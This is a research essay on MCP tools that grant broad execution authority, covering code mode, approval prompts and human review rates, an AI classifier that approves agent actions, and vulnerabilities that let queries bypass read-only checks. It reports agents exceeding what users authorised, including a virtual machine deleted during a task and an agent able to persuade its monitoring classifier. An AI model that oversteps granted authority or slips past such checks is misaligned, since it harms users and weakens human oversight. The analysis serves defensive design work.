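The static check searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and patterns, such as `subprocess.run` or a command that opens a file for writing. It assigns each match to a capability, such as command execution, and combines the matches into a weighted risk score. It's quick and doesn't run the server, but like the scan by Li and colleagues, it would flag `back_up_orders` as well as `run_command`.

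For the dynamic check, the program starts the server in an isolated container and sends its tools hostile arguments, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder or text that contains a shell command. A monitor in the operating system records the programs the server starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. This could in principle distinguish tools whose code determines which privileged operations they perform from tools that let the caller choose. If the auditor puts a particular command in an argument and the monitor records that command running, the argument controls what the server executes. But the published results give only risk scores and broad capability categories.

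Huang and colleagues tested both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static check flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it can't yet analyse JavaScript. The dynamic check flagged all nine, but the test included no harmless servers, so it couldn't measure how often that check raises false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7 out of 100, even though the planted flaw was outdated packages in one and a misleading name in another. The dynamic check may have been picking up things that any JavaScript server does when it runs.

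In a larger test, the program flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a collection of tools with malicious descriptions. Huang and colleagues also report 100% detection for samples that contain explicit signs of a capability, which is to be expected because the program searches for such signs.

Other audits come closer to testing a tool's authority. Padilla describes VIPER-MCP, a project that traced data flow through the code in 39,884 repositories to find places where outside input reaches a dangerous operation. That link between input and operation is the right one to examine, but the project's purpose is to find injection flaws, not to count tools that accept commands by design.

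*My Credentials, Please* (2026) presents MCP-FSD, which uses a tool's description and the server's configuration to infer which files the tool should need. It then runs the server and compares the files accessed with that expectation. This can expose a tool that accesses more than its description suggests. A tool described as able to read any file would presumably pass, since every file it opened would be within its stated scope. This kind of audit can show that a description is accurate, but the user must still decide whether the task needs a tool with such broad access.

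### How often do users choose "always allow"?

None of these studies measures how often users give a generic execution tool standing approval, and with it the tool's full authority.

Two studies address related questions. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examines whether applications built on MCP have approval gates, where a person must agree before the agent continues, but users can switch off the gates an application has. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) tests whether servers enforce authorisation each time a tool runs, and classifies more than half of the developer tools it examined as insecure. These are the server's own checks, which can work correctly even when the host approves every call automatically.

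Server operators can't supply the missing figure, because they can't see whether a person approved a call. Host makers could, but they would need to report, for each kind of tool, how many calls ran after a one-time approval, how many under a standing approval and how many with no prompt. A figure from one host might still not apply to another, because hosts differ in how much a standing approval covers.

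## Why do developers offer one general tool instead of many narrow ones?

Suppose a manager at the shop asks the agent which customers have had more than three orders flagged for a refund. With `get_order`, the agent would have to fetch all 10,000 orders one at a time and keep a tally. With `execute_sql`, it can send a single query:

```sql
SELECT customer_id, COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE refund_flag = TRUE
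GROUP BY customer_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 3;
```

The developer could write a narrow tool for this question, but the manager's next question might need another one. A general tool saves that work. It also avoids a long list of tools, which can cost more money and make the agent's results worse.

### What a long list of tools costs

A host normally gives the model the definition of every enabled tool before the conversation starts. These definitions take up part of the context window, the limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub, Slack and three monitoring services, whose 58 tool definitions use about 55,000 tokens. Within Anthropic, tool definitions have reached 134,000 tokens.

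A model retains nothing between requests, so most hosts send the tool definitions again at every step. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that takes twenty steps sends them twenty times. Providers discount repeated text, often by around 90%, but the definitions still take up space in the context window.

Long tool lists also lead to mistakes. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested how often three small models found the right tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it 98.4% of the time with 10 tools but only about 88% with 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell nearly as much.

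Newer models seem to handle long tool lists better. Anthropic tested a search feature that loads a tool's definition only when the model looks for it. On an internal test with a large tool library, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% with the full list to 74% with search. The later Opus 4.5 gained less, from 79.5% to 88.1%, because it already did fairly well with the full list.

Developers also have to write and maintain each narrow tool. Pydantic's *Your agent would rather write code* describes how an MCP server for Logfire, the company's software-monitoring service, grew to more than 40 tools, over 20 of them for dashboards. Each new way to filter a list needed another parameter, first for the name, then the date, then the tag. Pydantic's developers concluded that they were rebuilding a query language one parameter at a time and would never cover every combination.

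Cloudflare, which sells network security and hosting, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its API, which programs use to control its services, has more than 2,500 operations. The company began with a separate MCP server for each of several products, but Carey writes in *Code Mode* that hand-maintained servers could not keep up, however many there were.

### What one general tool gains

A general tool covers everything from the first day. If the shop adds a column to its orders table, the model can query it immediately without anyone changing the server.

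A general tool can also do several steps in one call. With narrow tools, each result normally goes back to the model, which reads it and decides what to do next. In Anthropic's example, the model must find which members of a 20-person team exceeded their travel budget. Calling a narrow tool for each person puts more than 2,000 expense lines into the model's context. A program can add up the expenses and return only the names of the two or three people who overspent.

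In *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, Armin Ronacher (2025) argues for a single code tool. His example is a server for pexpect, a Python library that controls interactive programs. The library's main class has 36 functions, and even a basic task uses three of them in sequence. Ronacher offered one tool that runs Python instead of making each function a tool. An agent used it to find the bugs in a small crashing program in about 45 seconds, over seven tool calls. The agent then saved its steps as a script, which repeated the work in under five seconds with one call. Ronacher demonstrated this on one program, and he reports that a similar replacement for Playwright's browser tools did not yet perform better than the original.

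An earlier post by Ronacher, *Tools: Code Is All You Need*, adds that code is easier to check. Someone who asks a model to convert hundreds of files can't easily verify every result, but they can review the conversion script and test it on a few files.

Models may also be better at writing code than at calling tools. *Code Mode*, a September 2025 Cloudflare post by Varda and Pai, suggests this is because training data contains code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. SQL and shell commands should have the same advantage.

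The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gave agents the same operations either as MCP tools or as text commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with tools. In a simulated web shop, tools did better, with 64.4 against 59.5, so text commands aren't always easier for a model. But the commands were specific to each simulation, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for SQL or Git, which models have seen many times in training.

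### How code mode works

"Code mode" is Cloudflare's name for a design in which the model gets a tool that runs code, and that code can call other operations. In Varda and Pai's version, the host converts each MCP tool into a TypeScript function. The model writes a program that uses those functions, and the host runs it in an isolated environment with no general internet access. Each function call goes back to the host, which sends it to the right MCP server. The model receives only what the program prints.

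Carey describes an MCP server that applies the idea to Cloudflare's whole API with just two tools. The first, `search`, runs code over a machine-readable description of the API and returns only the requested operations. The second, `execute`, runs code that sends authenticated requests to the API. In Carey's example, a user asks the agent to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, and the agent uses four tool calls to find the relevant operations and inspect the site's existing protection.

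`execute` is a generic execution tool whose authority covers every API operation that the user's access token permits.

Cloudflare has since added code mode to its portals, which put several MCP servers behind one address. According to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the feature is on by default, and a client requests it by adding a setting to the portal's address. The client then sees one tool, `code`, instead of all the tools on the servers behind the portal.

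The published savings are large, but some are only illustrative. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, reports a fall from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 without describing a test that produced those numbers. Pydantic later cited them as reported results. Carey's figure is a real count of the text in tool definitions, but the larger number is for a hypothetical server that offers every API operation as a tool. Nobody could have used it that way, because its definitions would not have fitted in the context windows of leading models at the time.

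| Change | Tokens before | Tokens after | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution (Anthropic) | 150,000 | 2,000 | Illustration |
| `search` and `execute` (Carey) | 1.17 million | About 1,000 | Count of definitions, against a hypothetical server |
| Searching for tools (Anthropic) | About 77,000 | About 8,700 | Example with more than 50 tools |
| Calling tools from code (Anthropic) | 43,588 | 27,297 | Average on complex research tasks |

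Carey's figure of 1,000 tokens also excludes the code the model writes and the search results it reads. Only the last row gives average use across tasks. Its saving of 37% is still substantial, but far below the 98.7% and 99.9% in the first two rows.

### Do agents do better with general tools?

Narrow tools did better in the largest test of them, though the comparison was with a web browser. In *TheMCPCompany*, Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025) simulated a software company and created 18,505 tools for its services, nearly 17,000 of them for Microsoft's Azure cloud. No model could load that many definitions, so the agent used a tool finder that returned the tools most closely matching a text query.

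The researchers ran six models on 175 office and programming tasks in three ways: with a text-based browser, with the tool finder, and with the required tools supplied in advance. Half of each task's score came from completing individual steps and half from finishing the whole task.

| Model | Score, browser | Score, tool finder | Score, tools supplied | Cost per task, browser | Cost per task, tool finder |
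|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | $5.02 | $2.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | $14.58 | $7.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 | $1.72 | $0.75 |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 | $1.17 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 | $0.41 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | $2.20 | $0.85 |

Five of the six models scored higher with the tool finder than with the browser, and all six cost less. GPT-5, the strongest model, lost only about two points when it had to find its own tools, while GPT-5-mini lost 17. This suggests that choosing among thousands of tools gets easier as models improve, which weakens one of the main arguments for replacing them.

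But the test doesn't compare narrow tools with SQL or a shell. Agents in both the browser and tool-finder runs also had a shell and Python, so the results show that adding narrow tools to those helped more than adding a browser. On seven harder Azure tasks, no model with the tool finder completed more than one. The researchers didn't try those tasks with general tools alone, so the failures may reflect how hard the tasks were.

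In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested code mode by building a simulated set of 12 servers with 42 tools and giving three open-weight models 119 tasks. In one condition the models called the tools directly. In another they had only a search tool and a tool that ran scripts, and the scripts could call the same 42 tools.

| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, code mode | Tokens per task, direct calls | Tokens per task, code mode |
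|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code mode used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Task success clearly improved for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. The tasks came from only 21 templates in a simulated setting, so the exact percentages may differ on real servers.

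The gains also depended on good documentation. Rai wrote short descriptions of what each tool returns so that a script could process the results correctly. Without these descriptions, Gemma's success rate in code mode fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their rates with direct calls, while Qwen's barely changed. Developers who switch to a code tool therefore still have to document the operations behind it, at least for weaker models.

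Rai also tested direct calls with a small model choosing which tools to show the agent. Nemotron then succeeded 56.3% of the time, about the same as in code mode, but used nearly five times as many tokens. Qwen and Gemma used around 40% fewer tokens than with the full list of tools, without a clear change in success.

Results on real services are less consistent. Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents a six-step task on a GitHub repository, using either GitHub's MCP server or its command-line program, `gh`. In thirteen pairs of runs with the same host and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run. The median was 0.93, meaning slightly fewer tokens with MCP, and the researchers called the comparison inconclusive. Practitioners had earlier estimated that MCP used 3 to 35 times as many tokens as command-line tools.

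The choice of host had a larger effect on token use. With no MCP server attached, the host that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the host that used the fewest. One host, Hermes, fetched the server's tool definitions only when the model needed them, and its completed MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of hosts that sent all 44 definitions every time. Hermes also differs from the others in other ways, so this doesn't prove that fetching on demand caused the difference. Zechner (2025), a developer who prefers shell commands to MCP servers, concedes that both can be efficient if built with care.

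Together, these studies support letting models search for operations and combine them in code. They provide much less support for giving a tool all the access its account has. Rai's scripts could call only 42 defined operations, yet they still produced most of the savings developers want.

### Who approves the calls inside the code?

Tool definitions also give the host names to use in its prompts and saved approvals, a benefit that token counts don't measure. When a developer replaces many tools with one, the host can no longer use tool names to treat their operations differently.

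Suppose the shop's developer puts `get_order`, `flag_order` and `cancel_order` behind a single `code` tool. If the model's programs can call only those three functions, `code` can do far less than `execute_sql`, because it can't change prices or read staff records. But the user can no longer let the agent read orders freely while approving each cancellation separately. A standing approval of `code` covers all three operations, and one call can contain a loop that cancels every unshipped order.

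Tool finders can cause the same problem even when every underlying tool is narrow. In TheMCPCompany, the model searches for tools with a finder and calls any of the 18,505 through a second tool, a gateway that takes the real tool's name as an argument. If a host stores approvals by tool name, approving the gateway once would cover both listing files and deleting a virtual machine. GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake during one of the Azure tasks. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues recommend research on human oversight but don't say how a host should handle approval for the gateway.

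Ronacher answers the safety objection most bluntly, in a passage headed "Security Is A Sham". Ronacher accepts that a tool that runs any Python may remove some of the remaining protection, but argues that this makes little difference because coding agents already write and run programs. That is reasonable for an agent that already has an unrestricted shell, but it doesn't apply to the shop's support agent, which can't run any code until somebody gives it a tool to do so. By December 2025, Ronacher (2025), in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, had gone further and replaced MCP servers with written instructions for using the shell, which leaves the host even fewer tool names to work with.

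Carey's answer is to limit the access token. When users connect to Cloudflare's server, they choose the agent's permissions, and `execute` can't exceed them. But users set this limit before the task begins. A user who grants permission to edit security rules gets no separate prompt from the host when a program makes a particular edit.

Cloudflare's developer documentation page *Code Mode MCP server patterns* states that "code execution does not replace authorization". It tells developers to enforce permissions and any required approval in the code that handles each underlying operation, before that operation changes anything. In the shop, the function behind `cancel_order` would have to stop and get the employee's agreement, even when a program called it. This can restore separate approvals because the operations still have their own names at that point. But the server's developer has to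 build a check that the host would otherwise have provided, and the user has to trust that it works.

Pydantic's developers wrapped their 40 tools as functions for a single `exec` tool, which can reach the outside world only through those functions. They list MCP's server-requested confirmation, which would let an agent ask before deleting something, among coming developments, but don't describe using it in `exec`. They also kept the original tools, which were faster for simple lookups.

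Anthropic's post on code execution warns that running a model's code requires isolation, resource limits and monitoring, but it doesn't discuss approval of individual tools. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the feature in the last row of the token table, does keep each tool's name visible. Developers choose which tools a program may call. Each time the program calls one, it pauses, and the developer's application receives a request with the tool's name, its arguments and a label showing that the call came from code. The application could run `get_expenses` automatically and ask the user to approve any call that makes a payment.

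Varda and Pai's original code mode would allow the same check because every function call goes back through the host, though they present this routing as a way to protect access keys. In both designs, the model can combine tools in code and the host can still distinguish between them. But asking the user about every call would lose much of the time saved by running the calls in code.

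## Can a person judge each query or command before it runs?

A user who approves each call separately never grants a generic tool's full authority. This one-time approval is the simplest remedy for these tools, and hosts already offer it. But it protects users only if they read the query or command in every call, predict what it will do on the actual system, and compare that effect with the task.

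A reviewer can approve a query or command that should have been rejected. A support employee may read a query in full without knowing what it will change. Someone who predicts the effect correctly may miss that the task needed only a narrower query. A database administrator who catches both kinds of problem in the morning may be approving prompts without reading them carefully by late afternoon.

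### A query that reads and writes

Suppose a customer asks about order 4471, and the agent proposes this query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM order_summary WHERE id = 4471;
```

This seems to do nothing except read one order. But `order_summary` is a view, a saved query that other queries can use as if it were a table. The shop's developer defined it like this:

```sql
CREATE VIEW order_summary AS
SELECT id, status, record_view(id) AS last_viewed
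FROM orders;
```

`record_view` is a stored function that writes the current time into the order's record and returns it, so staff can see when somebody last looked at the order. The agent's query therefore changes the database. This change is harmless, but the text in the prompt would be the same if the function also emailed the customer.

To predict the effect, the employee would have to know that `order_summary` is a view, look up its definition and then read the function's code. The developer who wrote the view would know the effect immediately.

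Even if users tell Snowflake's coding agent to always allow SQL, it may ask again before running a stored procedure with the `CALL` command because, according to Snowflake, it can't always determine what a procedure does. The host can at least tell from the word `CALL` that other code will run, but a query that uses a view has no such marker.

### Why software can't always predict the effect

A host could try to work out what a query or command will do and show the user a summary. This is often possible, but no method works for every program.

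No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would delete a file. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, deletes a file if the result is "no", and stops without deleting anything if the result is "yes". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to essentially any question about what programs do. It applies to languages that can express any computation, including Python and shell scripts. Simple SQL queries are more limited and easier to analyse, but many databases let a query call functions written in a full programming language.

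The theorem still allows useful checkers, as long as they can return "don't know". Claude Code has a built-in list of shell commands that it treats as read-only and runs without asking. If it can't fully parse a command, it asks the user, and in manual mode it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters, according to Anthropic. As a result, users also get prompts for some harmless commands.

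Another approach is to run the query inside a database transaction, count the affected rows and then undo the change. This would warn an employee that an update meant for one order will change forty. But undoing a transaction doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment that a function sent to another system, and the data may change before the real run.

A host can also use a second language model to judge the call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Its instructions are to consider an action's real effect, not just the wording of the command. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script.

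In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

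Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages and descriptions of its calls from the classifier's input, because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Human reviewers don't have this protection. Claude Code's prompt for `npm test` includes the description "Run the test suite", which may be the only part that someone unfamiliar with the command understands.

### What hosts show and what they remember

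A reviewer can't judge a call without seeing its argument, and can't review every call if the host has saved an earlier approval. Hosts differ more in what they display than in which approvals they save for MCP tools.

Cursor's *permissions.json reference* explains how the code editor stores approvals. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as of April 2026. The table compares Cursor and Codex with Claude Code and VS Code.

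| Host | Arguments visible before approval | Saved approval for an MCP tool | Saved approval for a shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes for shell commands, with a short description | One tool or a whole server | A command pattern, such as `npm test *` |
| VS Code | Yes | One tool or a whole server | An exact command or a prefix |
| Cursor | Yes, after expanding the call | One tool or a whole server | A command prefix |
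| Codex | Vaughan doesn't say | One tool on one server, until the session ends | Prefix rules |

All four match shell commands more precisely than they match MCP tools, so a user of `execute_sql` must either review every query or let all later ones run without review.

In Anthropic's products, whether a saved approval applies to a shell command depends on which tool runs it. Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app, runs shell commands through an MCP tool instead of Claude Code's built-in shell tool. Anthropic states that Claude Code never applies saved approvals for the built-in tool to the Cowork tool. But if the user blocks the built-in tool entirely, Claude Code blocks the Cowork tool too. Carrying over only the restrictions is safer, but it leaves the user without an equivalent way to pre-approve a few commands.

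VS Code gives reviewers the most control over a single call. Microsoft's *Use tools in chat* explains that a user can expand the confirmation dialog and edit the tool's parameters before allowing the call. An employee who notices that an update covers all of a customer's orders could add a condition limiting it to order 4471.

In the summer of 2026, a change to Cursor's display removed the arguments from approval prompts for MCP tools, leaving only the tool's name and the buttons. In *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user said the remaining choices were to refuse the call and ask the agent to explain itself, or to "Approve and pray". Another report, *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, concerned an `execute_sql` tool for the Supabase database service. The user who posted it had set the server to read-only and could not imagine allowing writes without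 seeing the queries.

Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and suggested asking the agent to state the exact SQL in the chat before calling the tool. This is a weak substitute, because an agent that had made a mistake or was following an attacker's instructions could state one query and send another. A user reported that a build from August 7 had fixed the problem, about a month after the complaints began. During that month, Cursor still asked users to approve each call, but they couldn't make an informed decision.

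Docker's MCP gateway, which sits between agents and servers, can require a person to confirm selected requests. According to Docker's *MCP access policies*, the prompt shows the name of the server or tool and a reason, but deliberately omits the raw arguments. The gateway requires confirmation again for each matching request, and rechecks the request after the user confirms. Each approval therefore covers only one request, but the user can't see from the prompt exactly what that request will run.

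Tool annotations don't fill this gap. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, no client showed them in the approval prompt as of March 2026, and clients mostly used them to decide whether to show a prompt at all. According to Vaughan, Codex, for example, may run a tool marked read-only without approval under permissive settings, but it always requires approval for a tool marked destructive, even if the developer has also marked it read-only.

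Showing users the annotations would help with narrow tools, but it would add little for `execute_sql`, which has the same label whatever the query. It also wouldn't reveal the risks of combining tools because, as the maintainers point out, each annotation describes only one tool.

MCP's users also disagree about whether confirmation prompts are worth improving. According to the same blog post, companies adopting the protocol want more annotations, while developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach whether or not anyone approved it.

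### How carefully do people review?

Anthropic's earlier post on the classifier reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Both posts promote auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the classifier.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive reviewer would approve 97 of every 100 proposed commands if 97 were safe and useful. Anthropic compares the approval rate with how users respond to plans, which Claude Code can present before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the difference between the rates doesn't measure attention alone.

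Users' settings are stronger evidence that many don't want to review each command. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had run it in a mode that skips approval prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval prompts. The surveys of MCP servers don't measure standing approvals. These figures partly fill that gap, but they cover only one host and its built-in shell tool.

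About half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written their own rule to allow some shell commands. An Anthropic post reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start other programs. The post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly half of all active users have an almost unlimited rule in the first case, and about a quarter do in the second.

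To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired a research vendor to run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved.

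The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers caught only 6. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a human reviewer at this level of attention adds very little to an automatic one.

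The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve everything quickly also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more people who were never reading carefully. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random.

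The study's 13.6% probably isn't the right rate for people at work. The testers had no data of their own at risk and hadn't built the system, which would make them less careful or less able to spot a problem. Knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Still, the command was clearly dangerous, and testers didn't need to know about hidden views or triggers to see that. Even early in a session, about five in six approved it. The rate at work would have to be much higher than 13.6% for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

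Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and found it in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. It still shows that serious mistakes get through manual approval in practice.

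Even a good reviewer would struggle to catch every dangerous call. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all ten out of ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An agent that makes thousands of calls a month could propose ten dangerous ones fairly soon.

### Should anyone review every query?

In Microsoft's post *Considering NL2SQL?* (May 2026), Jerry Nixon argues that reviewing every query is unrealistic and impractical. The post concerns "natural language to SQL", in which a model turns a person's question into a query. Nixon calls review unrealistic because it assumes that users are experts in both SQL and the structure of the database. Nixon warns that overwhelmed users will approve bad queries by mistake, and the business may then come to rely on the results. Review is also impractical, Nixon argues, because people adopt agents to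 reduce their work, and reading every query restores some of that work.

If the shop's agent runs 200 queries a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one, approvals take an hour and forty minutes a day. Thirty seconds would not be enough to look up a view and the function behind it.

Nixon worries more about wrong answers that look right than about deleted tables. In one example, a company's database links salespeople to regions, but imports from other systems have left several versions of each link. A correct query must first select the latest version of each. A query without that step is valid SQL, reads only the intended tables and matches the question, so a reviewer could easily approve it and get the wrong list. Least privilege wouldn't prevent this, since the query uses only data that the task needs.

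Nixon manages Data API builder at Microsoft, and the post ends by recommending a Microsoft product, SQL MCP Server. With it, the model fills in a structured request and the software builds the query. Nixon's role is a reason to be wary of the recommendation, but the argument about review doesn't depend on the product, and Anthropic's experiment supports the point about mistaken approvals. Nixon also accepts generated SQL during development, where a developer tests queries without production data and remains in control.

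Review is more promising when the calls are rare, short and important, and the reader knows the system. Suppose the shop's database administrator sees this once a year:

```sql
DROP TABLE orders_2019;
```

The administrator can read the command in a second and knows whether a backup exists and whether the accountants still use the table. A mistake would do enough damage to justify ten minutes of checking. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier post, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment didn't test reviewers of this kind, so the case for them rests on reasoning, not measured results.

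Keeping prompts rare requires a way to choose which calls a person sees. Several hosts let an organisation or user single out tools. VS Code can require manual approval for a chosen tool and remove the option to save that approval. Anthropic lets organisations mark a tool from one of Claude's connectors so that Claude Code asks before every call, even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts. Snowflake's agent always asks before it runs code inside a web page or reads the clipboard.

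These controls select calls by tool, which suits a narrow tool such as `cancel_order`. For `execute_sql`, they would ask the administrator to approve every harmless lookup as well as the yearly `DROP TABLE`. To ask only about dangerous queries, the host has to assess each query automatically first. VS Code has a mode in which a model assesses each call and the user sees only those it doesn't approve. If the model wrongly approves a dangerous query, the administrator never sees it.

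## Do read-only modes, allowed folders and address filters restore the limits?

A person who can't judge every query may still be safe if the server refuses the dangerous ones. The developer keeps `execute_sql` but limits which arguments the server accepts, so the tool's authority is already reduced when an approval prompt appears. In the shop, a read-only mode should let the manager count refund flags per customer but block a query that deletes orders.

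A developer can enforce a read-only limit in five ways. The server can match the query's text against patterns, parse the statement, or check the actions that the database engine reports while compiling it. It can also run the query in a read-only transaction or connect through an account with read-only permissions. The later methods in this list rely less on the server's own interpretation of the query.

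### Matching the text

The simplest read-only check tests how a query begins. The `read_query` tool in ExecuteAutomation's database server accepts any text starting with `select`. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes two ways around this check (CVE-2025-59333). PostgreSQL's driver accepts several statements in one string, so a statement that changes data can follow a harmless read. A `select` statement can also call a function with side effects, such as ending another user's session. The entry lists no fixed version.

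Akamai, a network security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found a similar check in StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. The check required only that a query begin with `SELECT`, so a caller could read any table. The server also accepted requests from the network without a login and passed them on under its own credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) covers only the missing login and gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Version 3.1.0, released in May 2026, fixed both problems. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-49257*, that version parses each query and accepts only a single read-only statement.

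Other servers search the whole query for forbidden words. AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools from Amazon's cloud division, did this in its PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reports that the list of forbidden words was incomplete before version 1.1.7, so a crafted query could change data in read-only mode.

*CVE-2026-85787*, an analysis on the HOL blog, compares the code before and after the fix. The old blocklist included the keyword that changes database settings but not a built-in function that does the same thing. One of those settings controls row-level security, the rules that determine which rows an account can see. The check could also miss a forbidden name if it was in double quotes in the query.

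A list of forbidden words has to include every dangerous feature of the database. PostgreSQL's developers add functions in new releases, and anyone can write an extension that adds more, so a complete list can become incomplete without any change to the server. A list of permitted forms is safer because the server rejects anything not on it, but the server has to parse the query to apply the list reliably.

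### Parsing the statement

A parser turns the query into a tree that identifies each table name, condition and function call. The server can then reject anything except a single statement of a permitted kind that calls only permitted functions. Spacing, quotation marks and comments no longer affect the check, provided the parser interprets them as the database does.

The restricted mode of Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, combines a check of this kind with read-only transactions. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that the server didn't check function names in the `FROM` clause, which names the source of a query's rows. A query could therefore call functions that read files on the database's machine.

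The read-only transaction didn't prevent this, since reading a file changes nothing in the database. PostgreSQL reserves these functions for administrators and accounts granted access, so the damage depends on which database account the server uses. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10. It affects every version up to 0.3.0, and the OSV record listed no fixed version as of its last update on September 6, 2026.

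The record uses terms from PostgreSQL's grammar for the parts of a query. The parser had apparently recognised the function correctly, but the server's rule didn't cover functions in that position, which a better parser wouldn't have fixed.

Parsing also shows only what the query contains. The parsed form of a query on `order_summary` identifies the view only by name, so it doesn't show that `record_view` will update the orders table.

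### Checking the actions the engine reports

A database engine has to work out what a query refers to before running it, and SQLite lets an application check the query at that stage. SQLite's *Compile-Time Authorization Callbacks* explains that while the engine compiles a query, it reports each action, such as reading a column or deleting from a table, to a function supplied by the application. The function can allow the action or reject the whole query. It can also have SQLite return an empty value in place of a column's real one.

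The Rust program described in Docs.rs' *mcp-server-sqlite 1.0.0* works this way. Its `execute` tool takes any SQL, and its source code installs the authorisation function on each database connection before a tool uses it. If a trigger on one table inserts a row into another, SQLite reports that insertion too, so the server can refuse it even though the query never mentions the second table. An operator can also deny access to a single column, such as customers' phone numbers, or permit only named functions such as `count`.

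The server's default setting is much broader than this. Its read-only preset allows every read, every function and every pragma (a command that inspects or changes SQLite's settings). SQLite stores a few of those settings in the database file, so a query can alter the file even under a preset that blocks all changes to tables.

SQLite tells the authorisation function the name of any function a query calls, but not what that function's compiled code will do. It also reports only actions that arise from SQL. The Rust server's `backup` tool copies the whole database to a path the model supplies, using an SQLite interface that copies the file's pages directly instead of running SQL. According to the documentation, every tool enforces the access policy, but the server would need a separate check to enforce it for `backup`.

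SQLite runs inside the program that uses it, so this kind of callback is easy to provide. PostgreSQL and MySQL run as separate programs, so MCP servers that connect to them normally have to rely on transactions and account permissions for checks inside the engine.

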